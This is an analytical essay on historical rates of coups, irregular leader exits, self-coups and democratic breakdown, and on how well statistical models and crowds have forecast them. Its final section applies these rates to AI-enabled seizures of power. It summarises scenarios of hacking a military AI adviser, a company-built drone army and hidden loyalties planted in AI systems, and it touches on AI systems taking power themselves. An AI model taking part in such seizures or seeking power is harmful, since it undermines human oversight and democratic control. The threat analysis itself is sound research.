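These figures are estimates, because the main publications on Archigos do not break exits down by type of regime. *Archigos transitions and tenure by regime type* (Beger 2014) provides code for doing so. The code uses Polity, a dataset that scores each country's institutions from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy), and gives each leader the average score for their time in office. Averaging can hide a change of regime. A leader who governs for four years at +8, then abolishes fair elections and governs for four more at −6,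 averages +1 and so counts as neither a democrat nor a dictator.

### Exit shares by type of regime

About two-thirds of dictators lost power by nonconstitutional means, according to Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. This category excludes natural deaths and constitutional processes such as elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik counted 316 nonconstitutional exits from 1946 to 2008 and could establish the cause of 303.

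| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share of the 303 | Share of all dictators' exits (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders forced the leader out | 205 | 68% | 45% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | 7% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | 7% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | 4% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | 4% |
| Natural death or a constitutional process | – | – | 33% |

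Uprisings, assassinations and removals by insiders roughly match what Archigos calls irregular exits, and they add up to 57 percent. That may be too high, because Svolik counts every forced removal by an insider as a coup, including the Soviet leadership's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a 2016 study by Frantz and Stein in which coups account for only about a third of exits in autocracies. With that figure, the irregular share would be 45 percent.

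The share for all other leaders can be estimated by subtraction:

- Irregular exits by all leaders, 1946–2008: about 350, based on the estimates by era given earlier
- Of these, by dictators: between 210 and 257, which leaves 93 to 140
- All exits, 1946–2008: between 1,350 and 1,550, based on Zhu's total of 1,780 leaders up to 2015
- Of these, by dictators: about 475, which leaves 875 to 1,075
- Irregular share for other leaders: between 9 and 16 percent

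| Kind of exit | Dictators | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 45–57% | 9–16% |
| Foreign-imposed | about 4% | close to 0 |
| Regular, or due to death or illness | 39–51% | 84–91% |

The "other leaders" include interim rulers, whom Svolik leaves out. Many of them governed briefly between dictators, when another coup was especially likely, so the share of irregular exits for democracies alone is probably below 9 percent.

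The foreign-imposed share is close to zero because none of the leaders in the earlier list of postwar removals, from Imre Nagy to Saddam Hussein, headed an established democracy. Foreign armies overthrew democracies before the postwar period. The last cases that *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) lists are Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Norway, which Germany invaded in 1940.

### The risk is highest between democracy and dictatorship

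Leaders are in the most danger in regimes that fall between democracy and dictatorship, which a two-way comparison leaves out. Goemans used data on 2,130 leaders from 1919 to 2003 to estimate the chance of irregular removal in five types of regime. The estimates below are for leaders who stay at peace, in conditions typical of their type of regime.

| Type of regime | Regular entry, within 1 year | Regular entry, within 5 years | Irregular entry, within 1 year | Irregular entry, within 5 years |
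|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Presidential democracy | 2% | 9% | 6% | 14% |
| Autocracy | 3% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Mixed regime | 5% | 23% | 15% | 33% |
| Transitional regime | 5% | 25% | 16% | 36% |

These percentages assume that nothing else ends the leader's time in office first. Most prime ministers lose an election or their party's support well within five years, so fewer than 5 percent leave irregularly. For autocrats, the actual share is closer to the stated percentage, because they seldom leave by the rules in their first five years.

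Leaders of mixed and transitional regimes face almost twice the risk that autocrats do. One plausible reason is that their opponents have enough freedom to organise but no dependable legal way to replace them. If so, a dictatorship that only partly democratises may become more prone to coups, even if full democracy would reduce the risk.

Leaders who enter irregularly face a higher risk in every type of regime, but the risk also depends on the regime. A prime minister who took office irregularly has an 8 percent risk over five years, compared with 14 percent for an autocrat who took office by the rules. The 8 percent estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, since few leaders of parliamentary democracies entered irregularly.

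Some irregular ways of taking power even seem to protect a dictator. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* reports that leaders who overthrow an entire regime, for example through a successful rebellion, are much less likely to be ousted than other dictators. Overthrowing a regime shows potential rivals that a leader has strong and loyal supporters, and shows it far more clearly than one general replacing another does. Fidel Castro, who led a rebellion and then ruled Cuba for about half a century, fits this pattern.

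Defeat in war increases the risk everywhere. For leaders who entered irregularly, starting and losing a war in their first year raises the five-year risk from 8 to 19 percent in parliamentary democracies and from 33 to 62 percent in mixed regimes.

### Military, party, personal and monarchical rule

Dictatorships also differ from one another. *New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. It classifies most regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces: the officer corps, a ruling party, a royal family or one individual. Uganda's Idi Amin was an army officer, but his regime counts as a personal dictatorship because he had pushed most of the army out of decision-making.

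Military rulers are the least secure. They lose power at a rate of 16 to 20 percent a year, not counting natural deaths and foreign invasions, while monarchs lose it at about 5 percent. Party leaders are only a little less secure than monarchs. Military regimes themselves end at a rate of about 13 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for monarchies.

Svolik's theory helps explain the difference. A dictator needs allies, but no court can make the dictator keep promises to them, so their only real protection is the threat to remove the dictator. Officers in a junta can carry out this threat because they command troops. A few dictators gradually take so much power from their allies that the threat stops working. These dictators are then most likely to lose office in a way unrelated to their inner circle. Joseph Stalin, for example, died of a stroke, Saddam Hussein fell to an invasion and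 Muammar Gaddafi fell to an uprising.

Personal dictators also have the most to fear from losing office. Exile, prison or death awaited 69 percent of them, compared with 37 percent of party leaders. Their prospects improve if democracy follows, but less than those of other dictators:

| Type of regime that ended | Leader escaped punishment when a new dictatorship followed | Leader escaped punishment when democracy followed |
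|---|---|---|
| Party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personal | 16% | 36% |

This gives personal dictators a strong reason to fight on instead of negotiating. Force, including coups and uprisings, ended more than 80 percent of personal regimes and more than 60 percent of party regimes. Military regimes more often ended without force, because officers who give up power can return to the barracks and keep their careers.

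### A leader's exit is not the end of a regime

Geddes and colleagues define a regime by its basic rules, formal or informal, about which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and the other 55 percent left the same group in charge. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another dictatorship, so at most about 22 percent of leadership changes led to democracy.

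Egypt, Iran and Tunisia illustrate the three outcomes. When Islamists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, another officer from his inner circle, Hosni Mubarak, took over and the regime continued. The Iranian revolution of 1979 replaced the Shah's monarchy with rule by clerics. After Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, some of his former supporters helped move the country towards democracy. All three rulers lost power by force, so a count of irregular exits does not distinguish between them.

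A regime can also end without any irregular exit. In Mexico, President Ernesto Zedillo completed his term in 2000 and handed power to the winner of the election, as the constitution required. The winner came from the opposition, which ended some seven decades of one-party rule. A regime can also end when the ruling group changes the rules on who is eligible to lead.

Deciding where one regime ends and another begins sometimes requires close knowledge of a country. Military men governed Bolivia for most of the period from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues divide their rule into three regimes: a populist alliance of officers and civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders from 1969, and Hugo Banzer's personal rule from 1971. They also count a coup within a military government as a change of regime if it transfers power from one ethnic group to another, but not if the new ruler comes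 from the old one's inner circle.

How stable dictatorships appear depends heavily on whether one measures the survival of leaders, regimes or autocracy itself. The average dictator lasted about seven years before being ousted, and the average regime about twice as long. Uninterrupted periods of autocracy lasted longer still, with a median of 28 years by Polity's scores, because one dictatorship often followed another. Forecasters will therefore overestimate how often regimes collapse if they count every dictator's fall as a collapse, and will miss more than half of the collapses if they count only transitions to democracy.

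How a regime ends is also related to what replaces it. Fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or changes made by insiders. Force may not be the cause of this difference, since the regimes that refuse to negotiate may also leave behind the weakest institutions.

### Are established democracies different?

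The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied about 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that constitutional breakdowns are rarer in countries with more experience of power changing hands between parties through elections.

Wealth seems to matter too. In *The Violence Trap*, Cox, North and Weingast (2019) measured how long 697 regimes, including both dictatorships and democracies, have lasted in 162 countries since 1840.

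| Years that regimes lasted | All countries | Poorer half of countries | 75th to 90th percentile of income | Richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-lived quarter, up to | 3 | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| Median | 8 | 7 | 12.5 | 60 |
| Longest-lived quarter, at least | 24 | 17 | 45.5 | 88 |

Regimes in the richest tenth of countries lasted more than seven times as long as the typical regime, while those in moderately rich countries lasted only a few years longer. Cox and colleagues argue that economies need political reforms to develop, but that these reforms usually become feasible only once the economy has developed. This can trap poor countries, and it means that part of the link between wealth and stability comes from the effect of stability on wealth.

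Treisman used survival models to estimate each democracy's risk of breaking down in a given year from conditions such as its income, economic growth and years of democratic experience. In the model based on Polity scores, doubling a country's income lowers the risk by about 35 percent if everything else stays the same, and each extra percentage point of growth lowers it by 8 percent.

The estimates for the United States are very low. They depend on how democracy is defined, so Treisman used several definitions, including those of the watchdog Freedom House, the academic project V-Dem and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy.

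| Measure | Estimated chance of US breakdown per year | Breakdown at the highest income per person | Breakdown after the longest time as a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 1 in 2,500 | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years |
| V-Dem | 1 in 1,400 | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years |
| Freedom House | 1 in 170 | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | – |
| Lexical Index | 1 in 5 million | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years |

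Apart from foreign occupations, no democracy in the data failed at an income per person above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. The United States had an income per person of $55,000 in 2018. By the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States in 2018. Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times as likely, though its risk was still only 11 percent. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to reach that level of risk.

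### How much can so few cases show?

Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the table's highest estimate for the United States is indeed 30,000 times the lowest. All four estimates are small, but an annual risk of 1 in 170 would mean a 45 percent chance of breakdown within a century.

The absence of breakdowns among rich democracies is also weaker evidence than it seems. If about 30 countries have each spent about 30 years above the $26,000 level, they have gone some 900 country-years without a breakdown. If the true risk were 1 in 300 a year, the expected number of breakdowns would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A risk that high, more than eight times the Polity estimate, is barely compatible with the record. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation implies, because the countries' records are not independent.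 Most were allies of the United States during the same long period without a great-power war.

Survivorship could explain much of Przeworski's result. In a hypothetical group of 100 new democracies, 50 are robust and never collapse, while 50 are fragile and have a 30 percent chance of collapsing before each transfer of power. The group's collapse rate starts at 15 percent. After six transfers, about six of the 56 surviving democracies are fragile, and the rate has fallen to 3 percent, although no country has become safer. A long record of peaceful transfers would still be good evidence that a country is robust, but the transfers may not have made it so.

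Democracies have also begun to fail at higher incomes and older ages. In 1997, Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy had failed at an income above the level Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup, as Kaufman recalls in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*. Hungary's democracy has since failed above that level. In Treisman's data, the failures at the highest incomes all date from 2014 to 2018, and two of the three longest-lived democracies to fail did so after 2007.

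The United States is a possible exception to the claim that no rich, old democracy has failed. Polity's coders decided that it had stopped being a democracy in 2020, but Treisman excludes the case because he considers their decision inconsistent with Polity's own rules and past practice. His argument is reasonable, but the claim partly depends on accepting it.

Treisman also tested how well simpler models, using data up to 1999, would have predicted the number of democracies that failed from 2000 to 2018. A model with only income and the state's administrative capacity predicted exactly the right number for Polity (22) and came close for Freedom House and the Lexical Index. For V-Dem it predicted 19, less than half the actual 40. Adding economic growth and each country's democratic history raised the V-Dem prediction to 46.

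### Elected leaders who erode democracy

Many democracies end without any change of leader. Treisman classified breakdowns by whether soldiers, foreign armies or the elected incumbents themselves brought them about.

| Measure | Coup | Invasion or civil war | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, since the early 1800s | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| Lexical Index, since the early 1800s | 51% | 10% | 39% |
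| Freedom House, since 1972 | 23% | 1% | 76% |

Because these incumbents stay in power, counts of irregular exits exclude between two-fifths and three-quarters of democratic breakdowns, at least until the leader leaves office. Incumbents now end more democracies than soldiers do. Treisman attributes this to the fall in coups rather than to an unusual number of incumbents turning against democracy.

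Leaders who erode democracy often leave office under the rules. Corrales and Stokes identified 27 cases of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six lost elections, in Botswana, Brazil, Hungary, Poland, the United States and Zambia. Another six left because of term limits, and South Africa's governing party forced Jacob Zuma to resign in 2018. In Archigos, these 13 exits would normally count as regular.

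Protest seldom removed these leaders directly. The clearest exception is Viktor Yanukovych, who abandoned the Ukrainian presidency in 2014 after weeks of demonstrations. Impeachment was even less effective, because these leaders' parties usually controlled the legislature. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became fully authoritarian.

In 15 of the 20 cases, the next leader stopped the erosion or began to reverse it. But the leaders responsible had spent an average of nine years in office, more than twice the average for all leaders in Archigos, which gave them time to weaken courts and other institutions. These cases may overstate how often the next leader stops or reverses erosion, because leaders who entrench themselves most successfully are the least likely to have left yet.

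Whether Hungary's democracy broke down depends on the definition of breakdown. It failed in 2018 by the V-Dem and Freedom House measures, yet voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after 16 years in power. *The Danger Is Real* (2022) criticised the political scientists Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao for "prematurely declaring" that democracy had survived in Hungary and the United States. Orbán's defeat four years later supports their view of Hungary. *The Value of Tyrannophobia* accepts that wealth protects democracies from failure, but argues that erosion is the more serious concern and that American democracy could erode much further without breaking down.

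Treisman (2024) still defends his more optimistic view in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, arguing that recent leaders have been no better at entrenching themselves than earlier ones. Kaufman, drawing partly on research from 2025, replies that the American experience leaves "no room for doubt" that wealthy democracies can backslide. The two claims are compatible, because Kaufman also accepts the strong link between wealth and democratic survival.

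Donald Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 also shows that an election defeat may not end a leader's career. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman says Trump tends to overstep traditional limits on presidential power, and leaves open whether American institutions and civil society can resist. Even if they fail, the result would not necessarily be an irregular exit.

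## How well have past rates forecast irregular exits?

Past rates have predicted the number of irregular exits over a decade fairly well, but they have been a poor guide to when and where the next one will happen. Statistical models improve on a single rate mainly by ranking countries by risk. Irregular exits tend to happen in countries near the top of these rankings, but most leaders of those countries stay in power in any given year.

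### The base rate from 2001 to 2014

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, counted 45 irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. They counted any month in which a leader left office irregularly, a new one entered irregularly, or both. Two of the 45 were irregular entries only, including one in Guinea in 2008, when soldiers seized power after President Lansana Conté died. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research programme, sponsored the work.

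- 45 changes ÷ 26,716 country-months ≈ 0.17 percent per country-month
- 26,716 country-months ÷ 12 ≈ 2,226 country-years
- 45 changes ÷ 2,226 country-years ≈ 2.0 per 100 country-years

This is less than half the average for 1875–2004.

The definition excludes direct removals by a foreign state, and Saddam Hussein is not on the list. Mullah Omar of Afghanistan is on it even though an American-led invasion toppled him, perhaps because Afghan forces took Kabul. The list also includes four changes of prime minister in Latvia, Romania, Greece and Bulgaria that a stricter coder might call regular. Without these five cases, the rate is 1.8 per 100 country-years, the same as the earlier estimate for 1991–2015.

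Coups since 2014 offer a test of this kind of base rate. Powell and Thyne's data include 17 successful coups in Beger and colleagues' period, or 1.3 a year. At that pace, there would have been about 15 more by the end of 2025. The totals in earlier sections imply that there were about 15, but the match is partly luck. Only about three happened before 2020, compared with a predicted seven or eight, and 12 happened from 2020 to 2025, compared with a predicted eight.

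### How a model improves on the base rate

A single rate gives Sweden the same risk as Mali. Beger and colleagues dealt with this by using a split-population duration model, which estimates how long countries go between irregular changes but allows for some countries being practically immune. It calculates two numbers for each country and month:

- the **risk probability**, which is the chance that the country belongs to the group at risk
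- the **unconditional hazard**, which is the chance of an irregular change that month if the country is at risk, given how long it has gone without one

The forecast for a month, called the conditional hazard, is the chance that a country is at risk multiplied by its hazard. For example, a country with a 90 percent chance of being at risk and a hazard of 1 percent has a forecast of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 percent for one month and 1 − (1 − 0.009)⁶ = 5.3 percent for six months. If its chance of being at risk were only 1 percent, its six-month forecast would be 0.06 percent.

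The risk probability comes from conditions that change slowly, such as income and political repression. The hazard depends mostly on things that can change within weeks, including protests and quarrels inside the government, which software counts in news reports. Both are necessary because, as Beger points out, income and type of regime easily separate Denmark from Mauritania but change too little from month to month to show when Mauritania is in most danger.

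Coups, revolts and rebellions have different causes, so the team built seven models, each with its own theme: the leader's characteristics, public discontent, general instability, protest, contagion from neighbouring countries, internal conflict, and finance. They fitted the models to data from 2001 to 2009, then used data from January 2010 to April 2012 to decide how much weight to give each one in a combined forecast, or ensemble. A model got more weight if its predictions had been accurate and differed from those of the other models.

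The contagion model received 68 percent of the weight, the internal conflict model received 29 percent, and the other five models shared the remaining 3 percent. These weights are based on only about a dozen irregular changes, many of them during the Arab Spring, when contagion was unusually strong. A calmer period might have produced quite different weights.

The models are also a poor guide to causes. One model estimated that leaders who had taken power irregularly were less likely to be at risk, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Goemans found the opposite using a much longer record.

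### The forecast for April to September 2014

The ensemble gave these eight countries the highest probabilities of an irregular change.

| Country | Probability | What happened in those six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28% | Petro Poroshenko won the presidential election |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 19% | The prime minister stayed in office |
| Yemen | 10% | Houthi rebels took the capital, but the president stayed in office |
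| Egypt | 7% | Abdel Fattah el-Sisi won the presidential election |
| Thailand | 6% | The army seized power on 22 May |
| Guinea | 5% | The president stayed in office |
| India | 4% | The opposition won the general election |
| Turkey | 4% | Prime Minister Erdoğan won the presidential election |

The probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, so one irregular change among them was roughly what the model predicted. A random ranking of the 168 countries would have had only a 3 percent chance of putting Thailand in the top five. But the team delivered the forecast on 8 May, after six months of protests in Thailand and two weeks before the coup.

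The team celebrated the result in a post on its blog, Predictive Heuristics, titled *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). The version of the forecast discussed there ranked Thailand fourth, with a probability of 9 percent. One reader objected that this meant a 91 percent chance of no irregular change, and that anyone who read *The Economist* could have listed many of the same countries. Beger replied that 9 percent was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a one-month rate. The six-month base rate is about 1 percent, so the forecast was about nine times as high.

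Whether the ensemble beat the base rate in this half-year depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. If Thailand was the only irregular change among the top 20, the ensemble scores 1.03 on those countries. Giving each country a 1 percent chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.98, because the ensemble's forecasts for Ukraine and Bosnia were high. The ensemble does better on a logarithmic score, which adds a larger penalty when an event happens after being forecast as nearly impossible. One coup is too little evidence to show which method forecasts better.

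The window also happened to close a month before protesters drove out President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso. His country was not in the top 20, so his exit would have counted as a miss.

### Why most alarms are false

Beger and colleagues also tested the ensemble on data from May 2012 to March 2014, which they had not used to build it, and it had an AUC of 0.84. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen month with an irregular change than to a randomly chosen month without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

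The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, so a model can rank countries well while giving them all a low probability.

To turn probabilities into warnings, a forecaster must choose a threshold. The results for the whole period from 2001 to 2014 show the trade-off.

| Warn if the monthly probability is above | Changes caught | Changes missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that were right |
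|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 22 | 22 | 2,199 | 1% |
| 1.6% | 4 | 40 | 77 | 5% |

A warning that is a month early counts as false here. Of the 77 false alarms at the higher threshold, 38 came within six months of an irregular change, and counting those as correct raises the share of correct warnings from 5 to 52 percent. The higher figure probably overstates accuracy, because it may include warnings issued after the leader had already fallen, and several warnings can refer to the same event.

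False alarms would be common even with a better model, because irregular exits are so rare. At the 2 percent rate found above, 1,000 country-years would contain 20 irregular exits. A model that gave a warning before 80 percent of those exits, and in only 10 percent of the other country-years, would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones.

| | Irregular exit | No irregular exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
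| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings, or 14 percent, are right. The model gives false alarms for just 10 percent of the country-years without an irregular exit, but there are 49 times as many of these as country-years with one. For half of the warnings to be right, the model would have to reduce its false alarm rate to 1.6 percent while still catching 16 exits.

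The warnings are still informative, because a country with a warning has a 14 percent risk, about 31 times the 0.45 percent risk of a country without one. An embassy might reasonably respond to a warning by updating its evacuation plan, but the risk is too low to justify evacuating.

Warnings would be right even less often if forecasts were made by month. With the same error rates and a monthly base rate of 0.17 percent, only about 1.3 percent of warnings would be right.

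Overall accuracy does not show this. The ensemble classified 99.2 percent of country-months correctly in the test period, but a forecaster who always predicted no irregular exit would have been right for 99.8 percent of them.

### Later forecasts by the same team

The team went on to publish regular six-month forecasts. In 2015 it issued them monthly, within two weeks of the start of each six-month period. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes this work and reports high accuracy on data that the models had not seen.

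An early forecast, for January to June 2015, missed Yemen, ranking it only 33rd out of about 150 to 160 countries. President Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi resigned that January under pressure from the Houthis, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. None of the seven countries on the forecast's main list, headed by Burkina Faso at 5.8 percent, had an irregular change in that half-year.

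Yemen ranked third in the 2014 forecast but fell in the next one. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) traces the drop to three changes: the team had added data from the 1990s, altered the models, and replaced some doubtful estimates of how many Yemenis were excluded from power. Restoring the old ranking required reversing all three, so Yemen's high position in 2014 depended partly on the doubtful estimates.

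For 2017, the team forecast only coup attempts. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave Burundi the highest risk, at 12 percent, and expected about five attempts worldwide, three of them successful. They warned that these totals were probably too high, because the models were trained largely on data from decades when coups were more common. The only clear successful coup that year was in Zimbabwe.

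The same models gave the United States a 2 percent risk of a coup attempt, or one every 50 years. Ward and Beger attributed this to its infant mortality, which is high for a rich country. The estimate is hard to believe and suggests that such models are least reliable for the safest countries, where there are almost no events to fit them to.

### CoupCast

CoupCast, a separate project that the political scientist Curtis Bell started at the foundation One Earth Future, estimated every national leader's risk of a coup each month. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, CoupCast's researchers used two kinds of machine-learning model, a random forest and a group of regression models. They trained the regression models on data from 1950 to 1974 to predict 1975, then added those predictions to the data and retrained the models to predict 1976, and so on. Combining the two kinds gave much better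 results than either alone, but there were only about 600 coup events in the data to train them on.

CoupCast put the chance of at least one coup attempt somewhere in the world at 88 percent for 2018, and by its own count there were none. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018* gives CoupCast's forecast for 2019 as 81 percent, and soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup on 7 January that year. Neither year's result tests the model much, since events given an 88 percent chance should fail to happen about one time in eight. The risk for the world can also be high when the risk in each country is low. If 160 countries each had a 1.3 percent chance of a coup attempt, the chance of at least one would be 88 percent.

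Before the coup in Gabon, CoupCast had ranked the country 47th in sub-Saharan Africa for coup risk, above only Seychelles and Tanzania. Gabon's income was high for the region, and its last coup attempt had been in 1964. But President Ali Bongo had been ill abroad since October, and the coup leader cited his frailty. The model did better with most other African coups. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* reports that half of those since 1950 happened when the estimated risk was at or above the 95th percentile.

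The analysts also expected coups to keep declining, shortly before a wave of them began in 2020. Their model did flag Chad and Mali in 2021, and both had coups that year. One Earth Future gave up the project that December, partly because its director doubted that the forecasts could influence policy. The published estimates end in August 2021, and the project's new managers planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

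Simpler methods may do nearly as well. Slides from Parus Analytics put the AUC of the Political Instability Task Force's two-year forecasts at roughly 0.8, about as accurate as "superforecasters", the top performers in forecasting tournaments. The Task Force's models mostly use a small, standard set of variables. A country's recent history is useful on its own. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* associates a coup in the past five years with about 10 percentage points of extra risk.

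### Crowds and language models, 2024–2026

From August 2024 to October 2025, 95 people forecast whether Africa would have a successful coup within six months, in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024). Until March 2025, their combined forecast at the end of each month was between 41 and 54 percent. Africa's 11 successful coups from 2016 to August 2024 imply a similar base rate, a 47 percent chance of at least one in six months. Counting only coups since 2020 would raise it to 62 percent.

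The crowd's final forecast, for the period from April 2025, was 28 percent. The coup in Madagascar happened that October. If each forecast covered the six months after it, the crowd gave its lowest probability to the only period in which a coup occurred. It had probably lowered its estimate because more than a year had passed without a coup. A forecaster who kept to the base rate would have done better on the final forecast, but the windows overlap so much that they amount to only about two independent tests.

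A much smaller group of six people on the forecasting site Metaculus also gave too low a probability. They put the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by February 2026 at 24 percent, if the United States attacked Venezuela before the end of 2025. The answer was yes, according to Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America*.

Language models can make such forecasts too, but their results on past events are hard to interpret because a model asked to predict the 2021 coup in Myanmar, for example, may have been trained on reports of it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore such information does not reliably solve this problem, and other work in which models changed their forecasts too little when given new evidence. It also cites a 2024 benchmark on which expert human forecasters did substantially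 better than language models, though that result predates today's models.

A fair test needs events that happened after the model's training ended. At the recent rate of two successful coups a year, collecting 20 would take a decade, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Forecasts of failed coups, protests and resignations could be tested sooner, but a model that predicts those well may not be as good at predicting successful seizures of power.

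## Which historical rates bear on a seizure of power with AI?

Coups, self-coups and the breakdown of rich democracies are the closest historical guides to a seizure of power with AI. For a rich, long-established democracy, the estimates below range from 0.4 to 19 percent over ten years, and they don't account for how AI might change the risk. Few forecasts of such a seizure have been published. The only explicit probability for the United States seems to be 10 percent, which its author called "very made up".

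### What would count as a seizure of power with AI?

The event to forecast is a person or small group using AI systems to take or entrench control of a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI.

AI systems taking power for themselves would be a different event from a person seizing power with AI, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Readers of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, discussed a ruler who thinks he controls AI systems that are bound to displace him later.

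"Relying on" also needs a threshold. If using a chatbot to draft a radio address were enough, almost every future coup would count as AI-enabled. A better test is whether AI did work that would otherwise have required many human supporters.

There are three main routes:

- **Officials or outsiders remove the leader.** In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that the armed forces depend on, and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. In another, the head of a company has robots build a drone army.
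- **The sitting leader seizes more power.** A president takes personal control of the best AI, uses it to win elections, watch the public and prosecute opponents, then dissolves the legislature.
- **A foreign state removes the leader.** Davidson and colleagues concentrate on domestic plots, but note that a foreign adversary might plant hidden loyalties in another country's AI systems.

Some takeovers would not show up in any historical class. Davidson and colleagues mention, but don't analyse, a company that grows until it owns most of the economy, perhaps without breaking a law. They also mention someone whose AI is so persuasive that people willingly hand over the government. If that happened through an election, Archigos would record a regular exit.

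### Which class fits each route?

| Historical class | Rate per 100 country-years | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irregular exits, 2001–2014 | 2.0 | Coups, revolts, rebellions and assassinations that removed a leader | Failed attempts and self-coups |
| Successful coups, 2020–2025 | 1.0 | Removals by soldiers or state officials | Failed attempts, self-coups and plots by outsiders |
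| Coup attempts since 1950 | about 4 | Successful and failed coups | Secret plots that never became attempts |
| Self-coup attempts, 1946–2020 | about 1.2 | Sudden, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders | Slow takeovers by legal means |
| Foreign-imposed exits, 1946–2004 | about 0.15 | Direct removals by another state | Coups that a foreign state only sponsored |
| Breakdowns of rich democracies | none in about 900 country-years | The end of democracy by any route | Power grabs in countries that are already autocracies |

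The first rate comes from Beger and colleagues' count of 45 changes. The third comes from Zhu, who reports 491 coup attempts in just over 12,000 country-years.

The rate of successful coups is the best match for the first route. The rate of all irregular exits is too broad, because rebels, crowds and lone assassins have caused about a quarter of them since 1919. A lone assassin with an AI-guided drone could kill a president without gaining any power. The rate of coup attempts is more useful for estimating whether anyone will try to seize power.

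Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a seizure of power by the head of an AI company would count as a coup only if state officials joined in, but Archigos would record the leader's fall as an irregular exit either way. There are few precedents, and they are old. In 1911, for example, the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray financed an expedition that helped the deposed Manuel Bonilla return to power in Honduras.

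Foreign removals are the least relevant type of exit for a rich democracy. No foreign state has overthrown an established democracy since Germany's invasions of 1940, and most countries that lead in AI have nuclear weapons or allies that do. The rate of 0.15 is more relevant to weaker states that a leading AI power might target.

Democratic breakdown has the advantage of covering all three routes at once, including self-coups, which are missing from data on exits.

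### How common are self-coups?

The most quoted figure for self-coups is 148 attempts from 1946 to the start of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. It is usually traced to a Washington Post article by David Nakamura, published on 5 January 2021. The article is a news report, not a dataset, so it is a poor basis for checking individual cases.

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) gives almost the same total, 147 between 1950 and 2022. This database came out nearly four years after the article, so it cannot be the source of the 148. The 148 may come from the Colpus dataset, which John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright published in 2021 and which also covers self-coups, but that is a guess.

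The agreement between the two totals is partly luck, because scholars define self-coups differently. Goldsmith combined eight existing datasets with new research and required a self-coup to involve a sudden, illegal move by the sitting leader. Another 90 incidents met only some of the criteria. Zhu uses a narrower definition, counting only leaders who refused to give up power when they were due to leave.

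| Count | Period | Self-coups | Per 100 country-years (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 1946–2020 | 148 attempts | 1.2 |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147 | 1.2 |
| Goldsmith, with doubtful cases | 1950–2022 | 237 | 2.0 |
| Zhu | 1945–2024 | 110 attempts, 87 successful | 0.9 |

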